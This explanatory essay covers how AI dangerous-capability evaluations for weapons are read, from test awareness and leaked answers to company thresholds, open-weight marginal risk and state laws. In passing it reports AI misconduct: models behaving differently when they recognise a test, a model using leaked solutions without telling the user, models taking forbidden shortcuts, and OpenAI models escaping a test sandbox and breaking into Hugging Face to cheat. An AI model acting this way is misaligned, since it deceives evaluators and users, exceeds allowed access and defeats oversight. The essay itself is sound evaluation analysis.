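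How this knowledge affects models' behaviour is much less clear. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 model said it was being tested far more often than earlier models had, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. Other evidence points to larger effects, but in opposite directions.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations from real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse on the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. Performance seemed to depend on how the models interpreted the test. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting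 malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match the test only roughly to real cases.

A small experiment on Fable 5.2 found the reverse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a programming task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by mentioning that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

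In Anthropic's audits of behaviour, awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

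These studies show that a model's guess about the purpose of a test can change its score a lot. They all measured propensity, so they don't show that models hide knowledge about weapons. But a weapons quiz is easy to recognise, and a model might refuse or give vaguer answers if it thinks the quiz is testing its safety, or do its best if it thinks the quiz is an exam.

More realistic tests would help, but OpenAI warns that a setting that fools one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even replays of real conversations can contain small inconsistencies that reveal they are tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have also changed a model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside testers rarely have the access this requires. The same paper mentions an outside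 evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. For capability tests, training the model on the task may work better, since it worked on models that had learned to underperform.

### Leaked questions and answers

Contamination can also make scores too high. It occurs when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, and the model recalls the answers instead of working them out. A model that had memorised a fifth of the answers and could work out 40 per cent of the rest would score 52 per cent.

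If a model saw the test questions in training, how much its score misleads depends on what the test measures. A model that has memorised a hazardous fact does know that fact, wherever it learned it. This contamination makes troubleshooting tests more misleading, because each question represents thousands of problems that could come up in a laboratory, and remembering the answer to one doesn't help with the others.

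Evaluators usually keep the questions private so that models can't train on them, as Scale AI does with DualChem, but then outsiders can't check the test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), on two open-weight models, includes a multiple-choice test that the company wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published. Evaluators can instead write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops, though a drop may just mean that the new questions are harder.

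An agent can also find the answers during the test. To test honesty, Anthropic gives its models programming tasks with the solution left somewhere in the files and checks whether they admit to using it. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70 per cent of the time. A tester who only checked whether the program worked would have recorded these runs as successes.

In the most extreme example, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS, citing OpenAI's preliminary account, reports that the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the hacking test they were taking. The cheating would invalidate their scores, but the break-in was stronger evidence of hacking ability than any result on the test could have been.

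### Tasks that are easier than the real step

Anthropic plans to stop reporting one of its biology tests because of doubts about what the scores mean. In this test, a model designs DNA fragments that should assemble into a virus and get past suppliers' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten viruses. Anthropic says the automatic marking may reject some approaches that would work and pass designs that would not produce a working virus, so the score could be too low or too high. Finding out which would require laboratory work that nobody should do.

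Harmless research shows that a design that looks good on a computer may not work when it is made. Musheno describes a study in which scientists used specialised models to generate thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked, or about 5 per cent. A test that scored the designs on a computer would have missed most of the failures, because the designs the scientists made had already passed their computer filters. Still, 16 working viruses is a remarkable result, and a 5 per cent success rate is no great obstacle for a laboratory that can test 300 candidates, though it would be a serious one for somebody who can test only three.

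A test can also be too easy because of who takes part. Anthropic asked some of its STEM fellows to plan an attack with Mythos 5.1, and the fellows found that they needed their own expertise to get useful information out of it. More generally, the company observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

Experts can also disagree about the same model. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a zero, meaning it offered nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search. An average of these ratings would not reflect any of the experts' experiences.

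### Better than what?

An impressive result may overstate how much the model helped if people would have done well without it. In an exercise for Anthropic, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease, a defensive task that stood in for a dangerous one. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic and its partner concluded that the model had largely made up for the generalists' lack of specialist expertise.

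That may be true, but every team had the model. Without unaided teams for comparison, the exercise can't show how large the gap would have been, and five teams are too few to measure a gap precisely. Seven of the nine participants asked thought the task impossible without the model, but nobody tested this, and people who have just finished a job with a good tool may exaggerate how much they needed it.

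A test result is less likely to mislead if the control group suits the threat model. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend judging increases in risk against appropriate base cases. The base case for a first-time attacker might be a search engine and last year's free models, while for a government laboratory it would be a staff of scientists.

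### How much does tacit knowledge protect us?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the best-known case that tacit knowledge limits weapons programmes in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues from the history of state programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo that money, materials and written procedures were not enough. Scientists learned difficult techniques by working alongside people who had mastered them. Teams held much of this knowledge collectively, so it was hard to move to another site, and secrecy kept apart people who needed each other's help.

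If she is right, language models have learned mainly the knowledge that was never the obstacle. A terrorist group would be worse off than the old state programmes, since it can't recruit openly or ask a colleague down the corridor. Its members might also fail to spot the kinds of bad advice that Anthropic's experts documented from Mythos 5.1, such as yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses, and scaling errors of a factor of ten or more.

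The reply is that a model can do some of what the experienced colleague did, such as suggesting why an experiment failed and coaching the person through another attempt. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge that AI might affect differently. Muscle memory, such as the feel of a pipette, may stay largely out of reach. But many small adjustments to a procedure are tacit only because nobody wrote them down, and a model could pass these on. It could also combine knowledge from several fields, which would otherwise require a team.

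There is some evidence that language models can supply tacit knowledge. OpenAI's unpublished test with Gryphon Scientific covers knowledge that people supposedly gain only by trying a procedure or knowing the right researchers. All the models in the 2025 report scored above 63 per cent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. Outside biology, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) found that models could work out unstated rules from experts' behaviour and help pass them on to novices. Musheno cites an argument by the researchers David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could also lower tacit-knowledge barriers for countries that already have nuclear scientists and industry.

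The disagreement is about how much of the missing skill can be put into words. A multiple-choice test can't settle this because it covers only what someone has written down. The laboratory trial with novices is better evidence, and it suggests that mid-2025 models helped modestly with most tasks but that most people still couldn't finish. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view for novices and the models of that time. It is weaker evidence about trained scientists, who already have the muscle memory and may lack only the kind of knowledge a model can supply.

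A score on a knowledge test can't be read as the probability of an attack, because building a weapon also takes materials and equipment. The WMDP Benchmark (Li et al.) accepts that these may be the true bottleneck but gives good reasons to test knowledge anyway. Automated and outsourced laboratories could make equipment easier to get, and some knowledge helps people get around a lack of materials or equipment. Knowing about a more dangerous weapon also raises the expected harm, even if few people can build it.

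### Multiplying the steps

A simple model helps to show how a result on one task relates to the whole. Suppose that a project has several steps, that all of them must succeed, and that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another. Then

overall success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the success rate of one step. With five steps at 50 per cent each, the project succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose that a model multiplies the success rate of a step by 1.4, the best guess from the laboratory trial for a typical task. The table shows what happens if it helps with one step or with all of them, and what happens if one step is nearly impossible and the model can't help with it.

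| Situation | Success rates of the five steps | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 50% each | 3.1% |
| Help with one step | One at 70%, four at 50% | 4.4% |
| Help with all five | 70% each | 16.8% |
| One very hard step, no help | One at 1%, four at 50% | 0.06% |
| One very hard step, help with the others | One at 1%, four at 70% | 0.24% |
| One very hard step, the others certain | One at 1%, four at 100% | 1% |

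A trial of one step could find a small effect, or miss it altogether, even when the effect on the whole project is large. If help multiplies the chance of success at each of five steps by 1.4, the chance of completing all five rises 5.4-fold, from 3.1 to 16.8 per cent. But the overall chance of success can never exceed the chance of completing the hardest step, which for a nuclear weapon is probably getting the fissile material.

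The steps are unlikely to be independent, though, because the same people carry out all of them. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time, while the other half succeed only 10 per cent of the time. The average success rate at each step is still 50 per cent. But the skilled groups complete all five steps 59 per cent of the time and the others almost never do, so the overall success rate is about 30 per cent, instead of the 3.1 per cent expected if the steps were independent.

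The model's benefit also shrinks. Multiplying the unskilled groups' success rate by 1.4 would raise it from 10 to 14 per cent per step, which still leaves them with almost no chance of finishing. Even if the skilled groups reached the maximum of 100 per cent, overall success would rise only to 50 per cent, 1.7 times the old rate instead of 5.4 times. Nearly all the extra successes would come from groups that were already skilled.

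The simple model also assumes one try at each step. With two independent tries at 50 per cent each, the chance of passing a step is 75 per cent, and the chance of passing all five is about 24 per cent. A language model that makes each try faster could therefore matter even if it never makes a single try more likely to work. Bad advice could also lower the chance of success, since a mistake at the start may ruin every later step without anybody noticing. The calculation shows which assumption a forecast depends on, but nobody has measured the success rates for a real weapon well enough to use them in it.

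### A checklist for reading a result

Musheno proposes six things that a dangerous capability evaluation should measure, including the harmful outcome, the resources the actor already has and the obstacle that the model weakens. Those questions and the errors described above give a short list to go through when a company or a newspaper reports a result:

- **Threat:** Who would do the harm, and was the tested step hard for them in the first place?
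- **Version:** Did the testers use a model with its refusals on, and how did they count the refusals?
- **Effort:** What tools, attempts and training did the model get, and was its score still rising when the testers stopped?
- **Recognition:** Could the model tell that it was a test, and did anybody check whether this changed the result?
- **Leaks:** Could the model have seen the questions in training or found the answers during the test?
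- **Remaining work:** Which materials, equipment and manual skills would a person still need?
- **Comparison:** Better than what: a search engine, an older model or a trained colleague?
- **Precision:** How many independent trials were there, and how large an effect could they have missed?
- **Defence:** Would the same ability also help the people trying to prevent the harm?

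## What result is enough to act on, and who checks it?

AI companies decide in advance what they will do if a model can help people make weapons. Their policies set capability thresholds, and a model that approaches one must get stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares these policies, found thresholds in every one it studied. The companies also commit to securing a model's weights (its parameters) against theft and to limiting dangerous uses. But the wording of the thresholds leaves a lot of room for judgement, and the company that wrote a threshold usually decides whether its model has reached it.

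### What the thresholds say

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Weapon | Degree of help | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | The model can "significantly help" | Filters on dangerous requests and security for the weights |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stronger groups, such as a moderately funded team with experts | Novel chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes | The model can "significantly help" | Protections against more capable attackers |
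| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful assistance" | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Highly dangerous new biological or chemical threats, and also known biological ones if the model works alone | The model enables an expert or does the whole job | Safeguards during development as well |
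| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | Any CBRN weapon | Uplift that adds severe expected harm | Security for the weights, and a written safety case before release |

The CB-2 row describes the threshold Anthropic used in June 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. The Google DeepMind row follows the September 2025 version of its framework.

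None of these thresholds covers conventional weapons. A model could hit every vehicle in Anthropic's drone simulator without crossing any threshold in the table. Anthropic responded to the misuse it found with new filters and usage rules. That may be enough for now, but no company has named a level of skill with drones or missiles at which it would have to do more. Anthropic's two thresholds and OpenAI's tracked categories also leave out nuclear weapons, but Google DeepMind's threshold includes them.

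The policies don't define "significantly" or "meaningful" with a number. In the laboratory trial with novices, the best estimate was that models increased success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, and a company could call that significant or insignificant without breaking its own policy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk, whereas established safety standards are based on the likelihood and severity of harm.

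Companies can also change what happens when a model reaches a threshold. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' frameworks to see whether the companies disclosed their changes. One developer used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level, and now promises to deploy it with mitigations. It announced the change in a log, but the same test result now leads to a different decision.

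OpenAI may change its levels when it finishes rewriting its framework. It was still using them on 5 November, when it rated its hacking model GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### Significant uplift below the threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Both can be true because CB-2 requires more than significant help to a capable group, which Mythos 5 can apparently give. The help must also extend to novel weapons much worse than anything in the past. If the model helped a well-funded team make a known weapon much faster, that would be significant uplift but would not meet this last condition.

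Nobody can test the last condition directly, so the evidence has to come from proxy tasks and experts' opinions of written plans. In Anthropic's trials with biologists, every protocol contained a critical error. Such errors support the verdict, but a well-funded team would have people who could catch some of them.

The verdict also shows a gap between the two thresholds. CB-1 covers people with little training and CB-2 covers new kinds of weapons, so neither covers experts who want help with a known weapon, though they could still do terrible harm. The biological cases in Anthropic's threat report suggest that this gap matters in practice, because most of the work on toxins got past filters the company had designed mainly to stop novices.

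### Acting without proof

OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its next models might reach its High capability level in biology. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) quotes the company's definition of that level as "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training". In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High and applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

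A simple calculation shows why this can be reasonable. Let q be the probability that a model has reached the threshold, H the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. Adding them is worthwhile if

q × H > C

If the harm is 50 times the cost of the safeguards, a probability q above 2 per cent is enough to act on. Waiting for proof, when q is close to 1, makes sense only if the safeguards cost nearly as much as the harm they prevent.

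But a company that treats every model as dangerous will refuse some legitimate requests from biologists and use more computing power each time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its Fable 5 model by about 85 per cent in August 2026 because they were stopping too many legitimate requests. Anthropic continued to block work in virology and toxicology that could be misused. OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

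A precautionary verdict can also be provisional. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach its Critical level for hacking. After more tests, it announced on 1 September 2026 that it believed the model had reached that level. By then, it had already strengthened the controls on internal work to protect the model because of the first verdict.

Precaution works differently for an open-weight model, because users can remove a filter the developer adds. If OpenAI had treated its open-weight gpt-oss models as High in August 2025, it would probably have had to cancel the release. It therefore sought stronger evidence by retraining gpt-oss-120b the way an attacker might, to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this version did not reach High.

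*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below a closed frontier model from OpenAI on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. That gap alone is too small to justify treating the two models differently. The decision depended on the wider set of tests and on how well OpenAI had imitated an attacker.

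### Beam and marginal risk

Reflection used marginal risk to decide whether to release its open-weight model Beam. In its Open Safety Framework, a rating of "Limited" means that a model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the range of threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. Reflection gave Beam this rating for both biological and chemical weapons.

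How worrying a result seems depends on the comparison. On a SecureBio test about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61 per cent, the highest of 13 open-weight models, against a reference score of 31 per cent for human experts. That looks alarming in absolute terms, but it is unremarkable as a measure of marginal risk because four other models scored within about a point of Beam. Beam also came eleventh on both tests in which models worked as agents on DNA design, and it refused 65 per cent of high-risk biology requests, more than all but one of the other models.

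Reflection's other evidence was a trial in which 20 novices planned a biological weapon on paper, half with Beam and half with Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been 1.1. Most people in both groups scored zero.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial couldn't measure uplift because it had no group without a model. The near-zero scores suggest only that neither model helped these participants much. The groups were also tiny. Only one of the ten Beam users scored above zero, which is compatible with a true share as high as 45 per cent. The trial is weak evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3, since one person accounts for most of the difference.

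*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers have no shared baseline for marginal risk, so two companies can reach different verdicts on the same evidence if one compares its model with a search engine and the other with a competitor's latest release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports comparing models with existing tools, but says most current evaluations don't do so systematically. It also warns that a comparison made at release doesn't settle how much harm could follow, because users can retrain the model later.

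### Does each release raise the baseline for the next?

A series of releases that each add a little risk can add up to a large increase. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Raman and colleagues similarly warn of a slippery slope if developers judge each open release against earlier ones. If R is the risk at the start and each release may exceed the existing risk by a share g, then

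risk after n releases = R × (1 + g)ⁿ

If each release raises the risk by 10 per cent, the risk is 2.6 times as high after ten releases and 6.7 times as high after 20, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference.

Defenders of marginal risk can still make a good case for using it to judge a single release. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, blocking another one protects hardly anybody and deprives researchers and small companies of a useful tool. A developer could also set g to zero by releasing only models that add no risk, so the baseline would never rise, however many models came out.

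Models with equal ability can pose different risks. Reflection says Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. Somebody with a fixed budget could therefore give it three or four times as many attempts at a task, which matters when a failed attempt has few consequences. Beam also refuses more than most of its rivals, which lowers the risk, but only until somebody trains the refusals away.

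A fixed limit would address the boiling frog problem better, because it stays the same from one release to the next. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends absolute risk thresholds alongside marginal risk, and OpenAI used both with gpt-oss. It asked whether the model could reach High, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. It answered no to both.

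But once somebody else has released a model that exceeds a fixed limit, a careful developer would have to hold back a model that adds almost nothing to the danger, while the more dangerous one stays available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety, so the developer could, for example, give vetted researchers access without publishing the weights. Governments can also reduce the harm that any model could do. The *International AI Safety Report* says better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. For biology, these might include vaccines and early detection of outbreaks.

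### What the law requires

The laws mostly require companies to test and report, without saying what result is acceptable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must publish a framework that explains their thresholds and tests. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outsiders were involved in it. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model's expert-level help with a CBRN weapon contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

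SB 53 affects thresholds mainly by exposing a company to a fine if it doesn't follow its own framework. The law doesn't require an outside test or set a pass mark. A company can still revise its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. That should make unannounced revisions rarer in California, though a company that openly weakens a threshold may still be within the law.

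New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements are similar to California's, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up the subject in SB 315. With several states making their own rules, a company will probably write one framework that satisfies the strictest of them.

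The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further on testing. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories have to assess CBRN risks, make a serious effort to elicit dangerous abilities and send a report to the EU's AI Office. They normally have to use independent outside evaluators too. They can skip this step if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none, or if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, which again raises the question of the baseline.

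The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a company policy in METR's collection, shows how a developer can put such duties into practice. It commits the company to independent assessments, deadlines for reporting serious incidents and a review at least once a year. But the company has to publish only summaries of its model reports, and only "as necessary", so regulators may learn much more than the public.

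### Who checks, and what can they see?

Government institutes often get access that other outsiders don't. OpenAI has worked with the UK's AISI and the US institute now called CAISI on biological testing and safeguards, according to Jackson. For nuclear weapons, only people with clearances can judge the most important answers, and the public doesn't see the results.

Companies also pay contractors to help with evaluations. SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models with the content filters off, and Irregular tests hacking ability for several developers. For the Beam trial, Reflection had a company called Nemesys Insights write the marking scheme with help from outside experts. They deliberately left out several key steps so that an attacker couldn't use the scheme as a guide. This was sensible, but it means a plan could score well while missing an essential step.

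The developer decides most of what contractors see, which version of the model they test, how long they have and often what they may publish. A contractor that wants more work from the developer may also hesitate to publish a harsh verdict, though there is no public evidence that this has happened with weapons tests.

Developers do much of the checking themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find ways past its chemical and biological filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* states that the company compared the two and met the goal in October, ahead of schedule. Outsiders contributed indirectly, because their findings set the standard the system had to meet.

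Internal checks can still lead a company to report embarrassing results. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic discovered that the filters had been missing from contractors' conversations with its models, then downgraded a verdict it had published in February. But the gap lasted 11 months, and an outsider who only tested the public version of Claude could not have noticed it.

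An outside checker would need to examine the test scores and also confirm that the safeguards named in a verdict were switched on wherever people used the model, including inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. A checker who looked only at the public product would miss the protections for research and internal use.

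### Who decides what counts as dangerous?

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that US policymakers have never settled what they are trying to prevent. Because they lacked a clear definition of AI weaponisation, they regulated computing power, which is easier to measure. A 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which SB 53 later used as well.

Limits based on computing power miss many systems that matter in war. Gupta and Reddie point to models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, which Ukraine's military runs on modest hardware. They also mention a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to recognise the radar and missile equipment on American and allied warships. Neither comes near such a limit. Company thresholds that leave out conventional weapons also miss these systems, but because of a choice about which harms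 to cover rather than how to measure them.

Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by what people intend to do with a system or what it can already do. Their definition covers physical, digital and psychological harm, as well as an "asymmetric advantage in conflict". It includes drones and targeting software, but it is so broad that it might also include a good logistics program. Regulators would still need to decide how large an advantage has to be to count, much as companies now decide what counts as significant help.

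Gupta and Reddie want evaluators to measure these capabilities with benchmarks that they keep up to date and run independently of the companies. CAISSI (CAISI in their paper) would design the tests, and the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power, would host the models on secure machines disconnected from outside networks. Independent researchers and civil society would have a say alongside government and industry. If a test showed that somebody could build a dangerous system on cheaper chips, the government would have to update its export controls.

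They also propose that evaluators state which ability each benchmark measures, which it doesn't, and how far the result is likely to hold outside the test. Evaluators should publish how they built the test and the overall results, and withhold only narrow details for security. These rules would have prevented some of the confusion over WMDP, which Gupta and Reddie criticise for measuring what a model knows instead of what it can do.

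Secrecy is the hardest part of this plan. A test of whether a model can design a working weapon would be dangerous to publish, so the public would have to trust a government body instead of a company. That body would have no product to sell, but it would answer to politicians, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration shows how quickly cooperation can become uncertain. Gupta and Reddie also acknowledge that a central testing body could become a bottleneck, that developers could train their models to do well on its tests, and that a state's idea of security could draw attention away from harms to civilians.

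Events rarely prove a threshold verdict wrong, because a dangerous model may never be used in an attack. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, Harvard, October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major attack with AI, and ends with nine predictions that events could contradict. Companies could similarly state, with each verdict, which later finding would make them change it.
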